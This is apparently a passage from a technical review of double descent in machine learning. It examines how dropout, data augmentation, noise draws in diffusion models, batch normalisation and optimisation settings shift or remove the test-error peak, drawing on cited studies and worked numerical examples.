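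Yilmaz and Heckel varied the dropout rate instead of the width. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, applying dropout after every layer's activations. Test error was U-shaped in the dropout rate and lowest when the network dropped 40% of its units. When they varied the L2 penalty on the same network, test error had two low points, so dropout may be easier to tune, although this result comes from one network on one dataset.

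### What the theorem covers

Yang and Suzuki's theorem concerns the expected test error of linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs and a fixed g. The exact error contains the inverse of a random matrix, which they expand as a power series in α = g/(1 − g) and truncate after the first few terms. The resulting approximation to the error falls as the number of samples grows.

The series converges only if

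g/(1 − g) < 1/(1 + √(d/n))²

where d is the number of inputs. At the threshold, where n = d, the right-hand side is 1/4, so g must be below 0.2. The experiments used g = 0.8, for which α is 4, sixteen times the limit. More data does not help much, because the right-hand side never exceeds 1 and g must therefore always be below 0.5. Early work on dropout recommended keeping between 50% and 80% of units, according to Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*.

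The theorem's condition also excludes the sample sizes at which a peak could occur. With a per-sample penalty λ, variance is highest at 1 + λ parameters per sample. For dropout, λ is (1 − g)/g, so variance peaks at n = gd. The condition holds only for sample sizes above gd, where variance falls as samples are added. With 500 inputs and 500 samples, g = 0.2 corresponds to a total penalty of 2,000, sixteen times the best value in the main example, so it is unsurprising that no peak appears.

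Truncating the series causes another problem. The theorem lists the omitted terms as order 1/n², but they depend on α and d/n and do not shrink if the numbers of inputs and samples grow together. With n = d and α = 0.2, the first omitted term in the bias is 0.16 times the squared length of the true weights, which is larger than the last term kept. The theorem therefore describes an approximation, as Yang and Suzuki acknowledge by calling the proof non-exact.

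They conjecture exact monotonicity for any noise level and any true weights. The conjecture needs g to be tuned, since the high-noise example above would contradict it at g = 0.8. With tuning, it holds for isotropic inputs in the limit of very large problems, because each cⱼ/n approaches 1, dropout becomes ordinary ridge regression, and tuned ridge regression is monotone. It appears to be open at finite sizes. The proof for ridge regression compares two training sets under the same penalty, but an extra sample changes every cⱼ and therefore the dropout penalty.

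### Exact results for random deletions

An older exact result comes close to the missing proof. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, fitted ordinary least squares to many random subsets of the inputs and averaged the fits. They proved that, in very large isotropic problems, the average has the same error as the best ridge regression if the subset size is tuned. In the example with 500 inputs and 500 samples, the lowest error under their formula is 0.39, reached when each fit uses about 61% of the inputs. A single fit of that size has an error of about 1.39, so averaging removes most of the error. LeJeune and colleagues link the procedure to dropout, but each of their fits has its own weights, whereas dropout trains one shared set.

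If a model deletes inputs only once, the peak moves. Ruben and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles*, derived the error of a linear model that sees one fixed subset of the inputs. Without a penalty, its error becomes infinite when the number of samples, n, equals the number of inputs kept, gd. This happens even with clean labels, because the missing inputs act as label noise. Dropout that keeps the same share of inputs also has its highest variance at n = gd, but that variance is finite because dropout redraws the deletions. Ruben and Pehlevan suggest averaging models that keep different numbers of inputs, so that their peaks fall at different sample sizes.

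The ridge formula describes the average over deletions, whereas training draws new deletions at every step. Clara and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size, the weights keep fluctuating around the ridge solution however long training lasts. Averaging the weights over training removes this noise. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) extends the analysis to training on one sample at a time and uses it to build confidence intervals. It also shows that the effect of the starting weights dies out under gradient descent with dropout even when there are more parameters than samples, which is not true of plain gradient descent. Neither paper derives a test-error curve.

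### From linear regression to networks

Dropout resembles ridge regression less closely in classification than in linear regression. For logistic regression, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* finds that dropout penalises rare but informative inputs less than an L2 penalty does. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that in linear classification the dropout penalty can stay bounded as the weights grow without limit, and can even fall as a single weight increases. An L2 penalty does neither, so proofs that rely on it to control large weights do not apply to dropout.

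None of the exact theories from 2025 and 2026 establishes whether dropout removes the peak in neural networks. Mori and Mignacco derived equations for the whole course of training in two-layer networks whose labels come from another, smaller network. Two units trained on the same examples pick up similar errors from label noise. Dropout trains them partly on different examples, so their errors are less alike and partly cancel. The best g falls as label noise increases, as it does in linear regression. When a network with two hidden units learns from a network with one, using a step size of 1, their formula for early training gives a best g of 0.91 without label noise and 0.62 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5. But each training step uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to fit and therefore no interpolation threshold.

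Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, prove that the penalty's effect persists in the limit of infinite width only if the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the width, which they consider impractically small. With larger steps and a fixed dropout rate, dropout becomes equivalent to random gradient masking, which computes the gradient with every unit switched on and then updates only a random subset of the units. Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, prove the same equivalence for networks with shortcut connections as their depth and width grow.

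Clara and colleagues analysed gradient masking in linear regression, which they call simplified dropout. When the data determine the weights uniquely, it converges to ordinary least squares and has no regularising effect. Test error would then still rise as the number of parameters grows towards the number of samples. If dropout in large networks amounts to gradient masking, the comparison with ridge regression cannot explain why their peak disappears.

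Yang and Suzuki's five-layer networks may be too small for these limits to apply. Maass and Chizat's result also holds for a fixed length of training, and its bound can loosen as training continues. The peak, however, appears in networks trained until they nearly fit their data. Gradient masking seems to help in practice, and Maass and Chizat cite small experiments in which it performs about as well as dropout, but they do not explain why it helps.

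## Data augmentation and noise added to the data

Data augmentation changes the training examples rather than the model. The number of different versions of each example that the model has to fit largely determines whether augmentation removes the peak in test error or only moves it. Adding random noise to the inputs is the simplest kind of augmentation, and its effect can be calculated exactly in linear regression.

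### Input noise as a ridge penalty

Suppose each training input x becomes x + e, where the entries of e are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v. The label y stays the same. A linear model with weights w now predicts w·x + w·e. The second part averages to zero and has variance v‖w‖², so the squared error, averaged over the noise, is

(y − w·x)² + v‖w‖²

Over n samples this adds up to

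Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + nv‖w‖²

which is ridge regression with λ = nv. Training on unlimited noisy copies of every sample therefore gives the same weights as ridge regression, and a well-chosen noise level removes the peak under the same conditions. In the example from earlier sections, with 500 inputs, label noise of variance 0.25 and true weights of length 1, the best λ is 125. The best noise variance is then 125/n, or 0.25 with 500 samples. Keeping v fixed as the dataset grows amounts to a fixed per-sample penalty, with the same drawbacks as a fixed dropout rate.

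### A limited number of copies

Many practitioners instead make a fixed number of copies, m, before training starts. Take one sample with noisy copies x₁ to xₘ, and let x̄ be their average. The squared errors on the copies add up to

m(y − w·x̄)² + Σⱼ (w·(xⱼ − x̄))²

The first term is m times the error in fitting the label. The second grows as the model's predictions differ more between copies. Its average over the noise is (m − 1)v‖w‖², so it resembles a ridge penalty.

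The second term stops resembling a ridge penalty in large models. For each sample, only m − 1 of the differences are independent, so across the whole training set the two terms impose n + n(m − 1) = nm conditions on the weights. A model with more than nm parameters can meet all of them at once, fitting every label exactly and giving the same output for every copy of a sample, so the penalty drops to zero. The interpolation threshold is therefore at nm parameters instead of n. With far fewer than nm parameters, the second term stays close to its average and acts like a ridge penalty.

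The table continues the example with v fixed at 0.25. It shows how far the test error exceeds the unavoidable 0.25, as calculated from formulas for very large problems.

| Samples | Original data only | 2 noisy copies each | 5 noisy copies each | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.96 | infinite | 0.85 |
| 150 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 0.75 | infinite | 0.89 | 0.65 |
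| 500 | infinite | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Two copies move the peak from 500 samples to 250, and five copies move it to 100. Augmentation greatly reduces test error at the old threshold but increases it near the new one. With 250 samples, for instance, five copies give a higher error than no augmentation. Part of the increase occurs because the averaged input x̄ still contains some noise but keeps the label of the clean input, and this mismatch acts as extra label noise. The peak would therefore appear even if the original labels had no noise.

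Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, derived the same pattern for the minimum-norm solution in very large problems. Augmentation acts as a regulariser when the numbers of parameters and samples are about equal, but the error becomes infinite when the number of parameters equals the number of samples times the number of copies. In their example with five copies, a new peak appears at five parameters per sample. They note that making copies in advance is particularly common in language processing, where good transformations of a text take a lot of computation. Small values of m are therefore realistic there.

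Simulations in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* varied the number of copies of each sample. With 128 inputs and k copies per sample, test error peaked at about 128/k samples. The peak became lower and narrower as k grew, and almost disappeared above eight copies. In theory, with Gaussian noise and any finite number of copies, the average error is still infinite exactly at the threshold, but the range of sample sizes affected shrinks as k grows. With 128 inputs and 16 copies, the threshold is at eight samples, a sample size few people would test. When the simulations used the exact average over all possible copies, the error fell steadily with sample size.

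At the other extreme, each sample has only one noisy version. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) studies linear models that learn to remove noise from data. Their test error peaks when the number of samples equals the number of dimensions, and the paper cites an earlier finding that choosing the best level of training noise does not remove this peak. The formulas behind the table also give an infinite error at 500 samples for every noise level when there is one noisy copy per sample, because a single draw of noise never averages out into a penalty.

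### Other augmentations

The ridge formula extends to any random alteration that leaves the input unchanged on average. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* shows that unlimited copies then add the penalty

n·wᵀCw

where C is the covariance of the alterations, averaged over the training inputs. Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, so C is v times the identity matrix and the result is ordinary ridge regression. Other augmentations penalise some directions more than others. Cutout, for example, erases a block of neighbouring inputs, and its error is comparable to that of masking the same share of inputs at random.

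The paper also introduces an augmentation that rotates each input by a fixed angle in randomly chosen planes. Its penalty is slightly weaker in the directions where the training inputs vary most. In models with many more parameters than samples, this keeps the bias about as low as that of the minimum-norm solution, while the variance is no higher than that of ridge regression, up to constant factors. In simulations with equal input variances, rotation, masking and Gaussian noise performed about equally well. With unequal variances, well-tuned rotation and noise beat masking. Gaussian noise needed careful tuning in regression, because its effect depends on the scale of the data, whereas rotation worked well over a wide range of angles.

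Augmentation cannot reproduce the negative ridge penalties that are sometimes best beyond the interpolation threshold, because the covariance C cannot be negative. Very weak augmentation does not remove the peak either, because the solution approaches an exact fit as the strength goes to zero. Beyond the threshold, however, even vanishingly weak augmentation can change the result, because the shape of C determines which of the many exact fits the model approaches.

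The theory also assumes that the alterations reach every direction of the input space. Mirror images do not. Any image is the sum of a part a that is the same when mirrored and a part b that changes sign, so the image is a + b and its mirror image is a − b. For a linear model, the squared errors on the two add up to

2(y − w·a)² + 2(w·b)²

The minimum-norm solution puts no weight on the part that changes sign, so the second term is zero. This leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with half as many parameters. Augmentation here moves the peak from d samples to d/2, but the peak is still infinitely high. Drawing the mirror images afresh at every training step makes no difference, because each image has only two versions.

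### Flips and crops in image classifiers

The standard augmentation for small photographs combines mirror images with random crops. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues padded each 32-by-32 image with four pixels on every side, cut out a random 32-by-32 window and mirrored it at random. There are 81 window positions, each mirrored or not, which gives 162 versions of each image and about 8 million versions of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A mislabelled image kept the same wrong label in every version.

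They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths with and without this augmentation, for 500,000 steps each. Both sets of networks had a peak in test error with 10% or 20% label noise, but neither had one with clean labels. Augmentation made the training set harder to fit, so the interpolation threshold moved to wider networks and the peak moved with it.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with augmentation and 15% label noise for 4,000 passes through the data, and test error still rose to a peak and fell again as the networks widened. Test error in ResNet-18s trained with augmentation also peaked when label noise was 5%, 10% or 20%, and on CIFAR-100 it peaked with clean labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* also reports double descent in ResNets trained with shifted and mirrored images and 20% label noise, with the peak slightly before the threshold.

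Counting each augmented version as a separate image predicts a much larger shift in the peak than actually occurs. Fitting ten outputs for each of 8 million independent images would take about 81 million parameters by the simple count that worked for the digit experiments of Belkin and colleagues. A ResNet-18 of standard width has only about 11 million, and the networks trained with augmentation peaked at smaller widths than that. This is probably because the versions are far from independent. Convolutional networks respond similarly to an image and a slightly shifted copy, and a network that has memorised a wrong label for one version needs little further change to fit that label to the others.

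The peak over training time also persists with data augmentation. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on augmented data with 20% label noise, using three optimisers and three step-size schedules, and found the peak reliably in all of them. The networks in *Two Speeds of Learning* showed the same peak and were also trained on random crops and mirror images.

Augmentation moves the peak towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak can end up at it, and one that was at the peak can become unable to fit its training set. The CIFAR-100 experiment tuned weight decay for each width, but none of these experiments did the same for the strength of augmentation, so stronger or better-matched augmentation might still remove the peak.

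Nakkiran and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to make the network fail. They trained ResNet-18s on 25,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The error on adversarially altered test images had a prominent peak as width increased, whereas networks trained on ordinary augmented images needed label noise to show a peak on CIFAR-10. Adversarial alterations seem to make the task hard enough to produce a peak without label noise.

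### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, the network receives an image mixed with noise and learns to predict the noise. Each noisy copy therefore has its own regression target, whereas augmented copies of an image share one label. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models show double descent and whether very large ones still do well.

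Ordinary training draws new noise each time the network sees an image, so each image gets one draw per pass through the data, typically about 2,000 in total. Urfin and colleagues instead fixed m noise draws for each of n images, so every network had the same nm examples to fit. They trained U-Nets, networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, on 32-by-32 greyscale faces from the CelebA dataset. The networks ranged from 29,000 to 240 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps without explicit regularisation.

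They combined these experiments with an exact theory of random-feature networks for very large problems. The theory uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that physicists widely trust but have not rigorously justified in every case. Simulations of finite networks matched the theory's predictions.

### Where the error rises and where it peaks

In the theory, p is the number of random features, n the number of images and d the number of pixels. The test error goes through three stages as p grows:

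- **Below p = n:** the error falls, and it depends on p alone.
- **Between p = n and p = nm:** the error rises, long before the network can fit its training data.
- **At p = nm:** the error peaks and then falls to a plateau that is higher than the earlier minimum.

The peak is at p = nm because each of the p features has d trainable weights, one for each output pixel, so the network has pd weights to fit nmd numbers. For a U-Net, p usually means the total number of parameters, so the corresponding prediction is a peak at p = nmd. With 2,048 images and eight draws per image, this is about 17 million, close to the measured peak. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold in general, since U-Nets reuse weights across an image and the targets are strongly correlated.

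The theory also has a smaller-scale counterpart to this peak, where the number of noisy examples, nm, equals the number of pixels. Urfin and colleagues connect it with the two separate peaks that d'Ascoli and colleagues found in ordinary regression.

### Why the second descent ends high

The plateau is high because the network can learn to handle new noise without learning to handle new images. Urfin and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. The largest networks had a very low error on training images with fresh noise, but their error on new images stayed above the minimum that smaller networks had reached.

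With enough capacity, a denoising network approaches the best possible denoiser for the training images alone. This denoiser moves a noisy image towards the nearest training image, so a generator that uses it reproduces its training set. Gradient descent still tends towards a smooth fit, as it does in regression, but here the smooth fit leads to memorisation. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting, as opposed to benign overfitting, where an exact fit does little harm.

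The split into bias and variance shows the same thing. Variance peaks near the threshold and then falls, as usual. Bias falls at first because small networks are too simple for the task, but in the theory it starts to grow at about p = n and levels off at a high value. More capacity cannot reduce this bias, because it makes the network better at the wrong task. In Mei and Montanari's random-feature regression, by contrast, both bias and variance fall beyond the peak.

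Nobody knows the ideal noise remover for real faces, so Urfin and colleagues could measure the bias of the U-Nets only up to a constant. They repeated the experiment on artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, for which the ideal noise remover has a formula. They trained 20 small networks at each width on 64 points, with eight noise draws per point. The bias again fell and then rose, and the peak was again near nmd parameters.

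The plateau is highest when the picture contains little noise, because the training image it came from can then be identified. With heavy noise, the theory predicts the familiar benign result, and the largest networks do best without any penalty.

### More noise draws

With m = 1, the theory reproduces ordinary double descent, in which test error peaks at p = n and then falls below its earlier minimum. At m = 2, overfitting is already harmful. As m increases further, the peak moves to larger networks, and with unlimited draws it disappears. The error still starts to rise at p = n, so the curve becomes U-shaped, with its minimum at a small network.

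In the linear regression example, unlimited noisy copies produced a ridge penalty and removed the rise altogether. Averaging over noise does not help here because there are too few images, and every noisy draw the network sees comes from the same n faces.

At realistic settings, the peak occurs at model sizes too large to use in practice. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 draws per image, the simple count nmd puts the peak at about 300 billion parameters, far more than such models have. Practitioners would see only the rising part of the curve and could reasonably take it for classical overfitting. This also explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree. One theoretical paper had found a peak with a single draw and none with unlimited draws, and an experimental study that used fresh noise at every step found no peak in test loss across model sizes.

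### Regularised diffusion models

In the random-feature theory, a ridge penalty removes both the peak and the plateau. When Urfin and colleagues chose the best λ for each network size, test error fell steadily as the network grew. At low noise levels, the best network overall is infinitely wide, with a penalty that grows in proportion to its width. Without a penalty and with more than one draw per image, the best network has fewer features than there are images.

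Urfin and colleagues used early stopping instead of a penalty for the U-Nets. With 2,048 faces and eight draws each, stopping every network at its lowest test loss eliminated the peak and the plateau, and the largest networks had the lowest loss. An early-stopped network beyond the threshold always had a lower test loss than a fully trained one below it. The ridge penalty removes the peak in the theory, whereas early stopping ends the U-Nets' training before they reach it. Urfin and colleagues did not test weight decay on the U-Nets.

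When to stop training matters more here than in image classification. In the widest U-Nets, test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 steps, rose, and then fell again. This second fall usually lasts in a classifier, but according to earlier work by some of the same researchers, any sufficiently large diffusion model eventually returns to memorising. The time this takes grows with the number of training images, so a larger training set leaves more time to stop safely.

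Early stopping also makes extra noise draws useful. With 16,384 faces, the lowest test loss that a network reached during training fell as the number of draws, m, rose to about 16, and then levelled off. According to the theory, extra draws raise the error of the largest networks when there is no regularisation.

Urfin and colleagues also scored the generated faces by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The early-stopped networks still showed double descent in this distance as they grew. At 1.8 million parameters, the size at which the distance first got worse, it kept improving throughout training, long after the test loss had passed its minimum. Urfin and colleagues suspect that stopping each network at its best distance would remove the peak in the distance, but they did not test this across network sizes. The distance also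 does not penalise copying, so a model that reproduced its training set exactly would score well. However, fewer than one in a thousand faces generated by the 1.8-million-parameter network were copies, so memorisation does not explain its improvement.

All the U-Net results come from one collection of small greyscale faces and from networks much smaller than current image generators.

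## Batch normalisation and the shape of the optimisation problem

A smoother optimisation landscape is a more plausible explanation for batch normalisation than for any other regulariser, because researchers have measured the smoothing directly. But the smoothing makes a solution easier to reach without improving it, and near the interpolation threshold, easier optimisation can raise the peak in test error.

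### What batch normalisation does

During training, a batch normalisation layer takes each unit's outputs for a small batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the results by γ and adds β, two numbers that the network learns. If a unit outputs 2, 4, 4 and 6 for a batch of four examples, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the normalised outputs are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With γ = 1.41 and β = 4, the layer would restore the original values.

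Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to keep the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers changed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found evidence against this explanation. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after every normalisation layer, changing the noise's mean and spread at each step. This made each layer's inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained much better than the unnormalised one, and almost as well as an ordinary batch-normalised network.

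Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the training loss as a function of the weights. At each training step, they moved along the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Without normalisation, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed up to nearly a hundred times as much as it did with normalisation. In a batch-normalised network, the gradient remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling the outputs, such as dividing by their largest absolute value, had a similar effect.

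Their main theorem explains part of the smoothing. Adding the same amount to all of a unit's outputs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, makes no difference after normalisation. The gradient therefore loses its components in those two directions. If g is the gradient that the unit's m outputs would have without normalisation, and ŷ the normalised outputs, the squared length of the new gradient is at most

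(γ²/σ²)·(‖g‖² − (Σg)²/m − (g·ŷ)²/m)

In the example with four outputs, if γ = σ and the gradient is (3, 1, −1, 1), normalisation reduces the gradient's squared length from 12 to 6. The common shift accounts for 4 of the reduction and the scaling for 2. The theorem covers a single normalisation layer at one moment in training, with γ and β held fixed. Santurkar and colleagues prove only a worst-case bound for the weights themselves.

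They also observe that a unit with normalisation can still produce any outputs it could produce without it, if γ equals σ and β equals the mean. Normalisation therefore keeps every minimum of the original loss, including any that overfits badly.

In linear regression, dividing each input by its standard deviation multiplies the corresponding weight by the same number and leaves the predictions of ordinary least squares exactly the same. At the interpolation threshold there is only one exact fit, so normalising the inputs does not change the height of the peak. Beyond the threshold, normalising can change which of the many exact fits has the smallest weights.

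In a network, the mean and standard deviation also vary from batch to batch, which adds some noise to training and may have a regularising effect of its own. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that a smoother landscape may also help by leading training to flatter minima, but they leave this for future work.

### How a penalty changes the solution

An L2 penalty also reshapes the training loss, but it changes the minimum as well as the path to it. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes along a direction in weight space. In least squares, this curvature is proportional to the square of the direction's singular value s. The directions that amplify label noise most have the smallest singular values, so they are also the flattest.

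Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to networks that learn all their layers. They calculated how much the loss on a new sample would fall if that sample joined the training set. A large fall means that a single sample can change the fit a great deal, so the current fit is unstable and its test loss is high. The weights would move furthest in the flattest directions. From this, Singh and colleagues derived a lower bound on the test loss that is proportional to

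1/(smallest non-zero curvature + λ)

apart from a term close to the training loss. Without a penalty, the smallest non-zero curvature approaches zero at the threshold and the bound becomes infinite. A positive λ keeps the term below 1/λ. If the smallest curvature is 0.0001, for example, a λ of 0.01 reduces the term from 10,000 to 99.

Singh and colleagues use this to explain why a suitable penalty weakens or removes the peak. The explanation is good but not a proof, because a finite lower bound does not prevent the test loss from rising. Their theorem about the peak concerns unpenalised networks with one output, squared loss and an unlimited number of samples and parameters. It also assumes that training changes the smallest curvature by no more than a constant factor.

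They checked the prediction on two- and three-layer networks small enough to calculate every curvature exactly, using a reduced but harder version of the handwritten digits. After 5,000 passes through the data, the test loss peaked where the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of samples times the number of classes, as it did for Belkin and colleagues. The smallest non-zero curvature fell almost to zero at the same network size.

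The results were different with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Test loss peaked at about one parameter per sample, while test error peaked only slightly. Near this size, the curvature at the solution approached zero in every direction, not just the flattest one, so the landscape was nearly flat where the test loss was worst. Singh and colleagues ask whether this is an exception to the common belief that flat minima generalise better.

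Batch normalisation reduces the slope of the loss and makes that slope change less abruptly, whereas an L2 penalty makes flat directions more curved. An L1 penalty makes the loss less smooth, because the penalty's slope jumps from −λ to λ as a weight passes through zero. "Smoothing" is therefore a poor description of what penalties do. The optimally tuned lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, still had no peak at the threshold, so a smoother landscape cannot be the common mechanism in the claim credited to "Mei et al. 2019".

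### Easier optimisation can expose the peak

Making a least-squares problem better conditioned is different from making its solution better, and a single direction is enough to show this. Suppose the curvature along one direction is 0.0001, so the singular value s is 0.01, and the labels have an error of 1 in that direction. The exact fit then gets the weight wrong by 1/0.01 = 100, which is a squared error of 10,000.

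The table shows how this error builds up when gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 1. The third column changes the units of the weight, which raises the curvature to 0.1 but leaves the exact fit unchanged. The last column adds an L2 penalty of 0.01 to the original problem.

| Steps | Original problem | Better conditioned, same solution | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
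| 1,000 | 91 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3,996 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 9,999 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Better conditioning makes the full error appear earlier in training, while the penalty prevents it however long training continues. In the original problem, the error is still small after 100 steps only because gradient descent has hardly begun to fit this direction.

*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) reports the same effect in experiments. Its main experiments used random-feature models trained on small sets of handwritten digits, with squared loss and no added label noise, weight decay, dropout or early stopping. In the standard set-up, each model trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and test error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of images.

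Liu and Flanigan then changed one setting at a time. Rescaling the pixels to a standard mean and spread lowered the condition number of the feature matrix and produced a strong peak in test error. With raw pixels, the training loss at the threshold stayed higher and the peak disappeared. Like batch normalisation, this rescaling makes optimisation easier, but it happens only once, before training.

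A small step size, a rapidly shrinking step size or a large batch also removed the peak. These settings slow the optimiser down or reduce the number of updates it makes, without changing the condition number. Shrinking the features removed the peak too. Liu and Flanigan attribute this to worse conditioning, but multiplying every feature by the same constant scales all the singular values equally, so the condition number stays the same. With a fixed step size, smaller features mainly slow training down.

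When they trained the slow models ten times as long, the peak returned in every case. For small step sizes and large batches, the new curves exactly matched those from the faster settings. Solving for the weights directly, which gives a much lower training loss than gradient descent, raised the test error at the threshold almost to the level of random guessing. Two-layer networks gave similar results. In these experiments, slow optimisation worked like early stopping, because training ended before the peak appeared.

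The peak in test error can appear well after training error reaches zero. Near the threshold, the models classified every training image correctly after about 50 passes, but the peak did not appear until at least 200. Once the models stop making training mistakes, the squared loss keeps falling and the weights keep growing along the flat directions.

Liu and Flanigan conclude that double descent appears if and only if the optimiser finds a minimum with a low enough loss. Liu (2023) found in *Understanding the Role of Optimization and Loss Function in Double Descent* that this rule depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy falls exponentially towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. Random-feature models and two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy had little or no peak in test error, even with ten times as much training. Giving squared loss the same exponential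 tail removed its peak, and removing the tail from cross-entropy brought the peak back. Cross-entropy does not protect deep networks in the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers with it, and test error still peaked when the labels were noisy.

### When unfinished training causes the error

In one situation, easier optimisation should reduce the error near the threshold. If the labels contain no noise and the model can represent the target exactly, the exact fit at the threshold is perfect, and any error there comes from stopping too soon. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, studied this case as part of their analysis of gradient descent in least squares. Their upper bound on the test error above the unavoidable level is the average, over training sets, of

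A(1 − αv)^(2T) + 4σ²/(nv²) + B

where v is the smallest non-zero curvature, α the step size, T the number of steps, n the number of samples and σ² the variance of the label noise. A depends on the true weights and the random starting weights. B is the error from directions that the samples do not cover.

Without label noise, the middle term vanishes. In large problems with isotropic inputs, v approaches (√r − 1)², where r is the number of parameters per sample. With a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the factor multiplying A is 1 at the threshold, 0.79 with 10% more parameters than samples, and 0.006 with 50% more. Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that optimisation alone explains double descent when there is no label noise. More steps or better conditioning would shrink the term containing A.

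That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. Singh and colleagues point out that an upper bound cannot establish double descent, because the bound can peak where the error does not. This kind of peak would also be limited in height. Without noise, and with a small enough step size, gradient descent never moves the weights further from their true values along any direction of the data, so with isotropic inputs the test error cannot exceed its value at the start of training. The usual peak has no such limit, because it comes from fitting noise or a part of the target that the model cannot represent.

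Kuzborskij and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of digits or clothing and measured the curvature of a least-squares problem with the last hidden layer's outputs as its inputs. The smallest non-zero curvature dipped when that layer had about 1,000 units, and test error had a small peak at about the same width. The dip was present before training and persisted throughout. A network with three hidden layers had a deeper dip and a higher peak than a network with one.

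Here worse conditioning came with a higher peak, whereas Liu and Flanigan found the reverse. Both results are possible because a flatter direction amplifies errors more but takes longer to fit. In the example behind the table, the squared error after 1,000 steps of gradient descent is 100 at a curvature of 0.01, 400 at 0.001, 91 at 0.0001 and 10 at 0.00001. Flatter directions add more error until they become too flat for gradient descent to fit in the time available. Longer training moves that point towards flatter directions. This may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because depth changes much else about a network.

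### Smoothness between inputs

A third meaning of smoothness concerns the function the network has learned, which is smooth if its output changes little when the input changes slightly. In linear regression, the slope of the prediction with respect to the inputs is the weight vector, so an L2 penalty makes the function smoother by keeping the weights small. In a deep network, the size of the weights is a much less reliable guide to how smooth the function is.

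*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measures this kind of smoothness in convolutional networks of 64 widths. For each training image, the researchers calculated how steeply the loss changed with its pixels. They also followed paths of slightly altered images, made by removing fine detail from the original, to see how far any smoothness extended.

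The networks were trained for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, without batch normalisation, data augmentation or weight decay. The loss was steepest and most curved around the training images at width 15, the interpolation threshold, and test error peaked near that width. In wider networks, the loss was much flatter around each image. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, and in Transformers trained to translate.

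Gamba and colleagues found that the steepness of the loss also rose and fell in ResNet-18s trained with data augmentation. These networks reached the threshold at width 18. The paper's main text lists batch normalisation among their settings, but an appendix describes them as having none. The result is therefore weak evidence about batch normalisation, although it shows that the pattern holds with data augmentation and another optimiser.

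A smooth function can still be inaccurate. The widest networks predicted the wrong labels as smoothly as the right ones, over a large region around each mislabelled image. To separate smoothness from accuracy, Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in each of 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Wider networks were smoother around images with either clean or corrupted labels, but test error showed double descent only for the untouched classes.

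They also trained ResNets on entirely random labels. Steepness over the regions around the training images still peaked near the threshold and then fell, while the test error stayed close to chance at every width. Extra width seems to produce smoothness even when the labels are random. The smoothness helps the network classify new images when most of the nearby training labels are correct.

These experiments varied network width, not regularisation strength. They make it plausible that a regulariser could lower the peak by smoothing the learned function, but they do not test this.

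### Networks with and without batch normalisation

No published experiment appears to compare the double-descent curves of otherwise identical networks with and without batch normalisation. Santurkar and colleagues trained matching networks, but at only one size. Test accuracy was 83% with batch normalisation and 80% without it; with data augmentation, it was 92% and 88% respectively. An improvement at one size could come from a lower peak, a shifted peak or better performance at every size.

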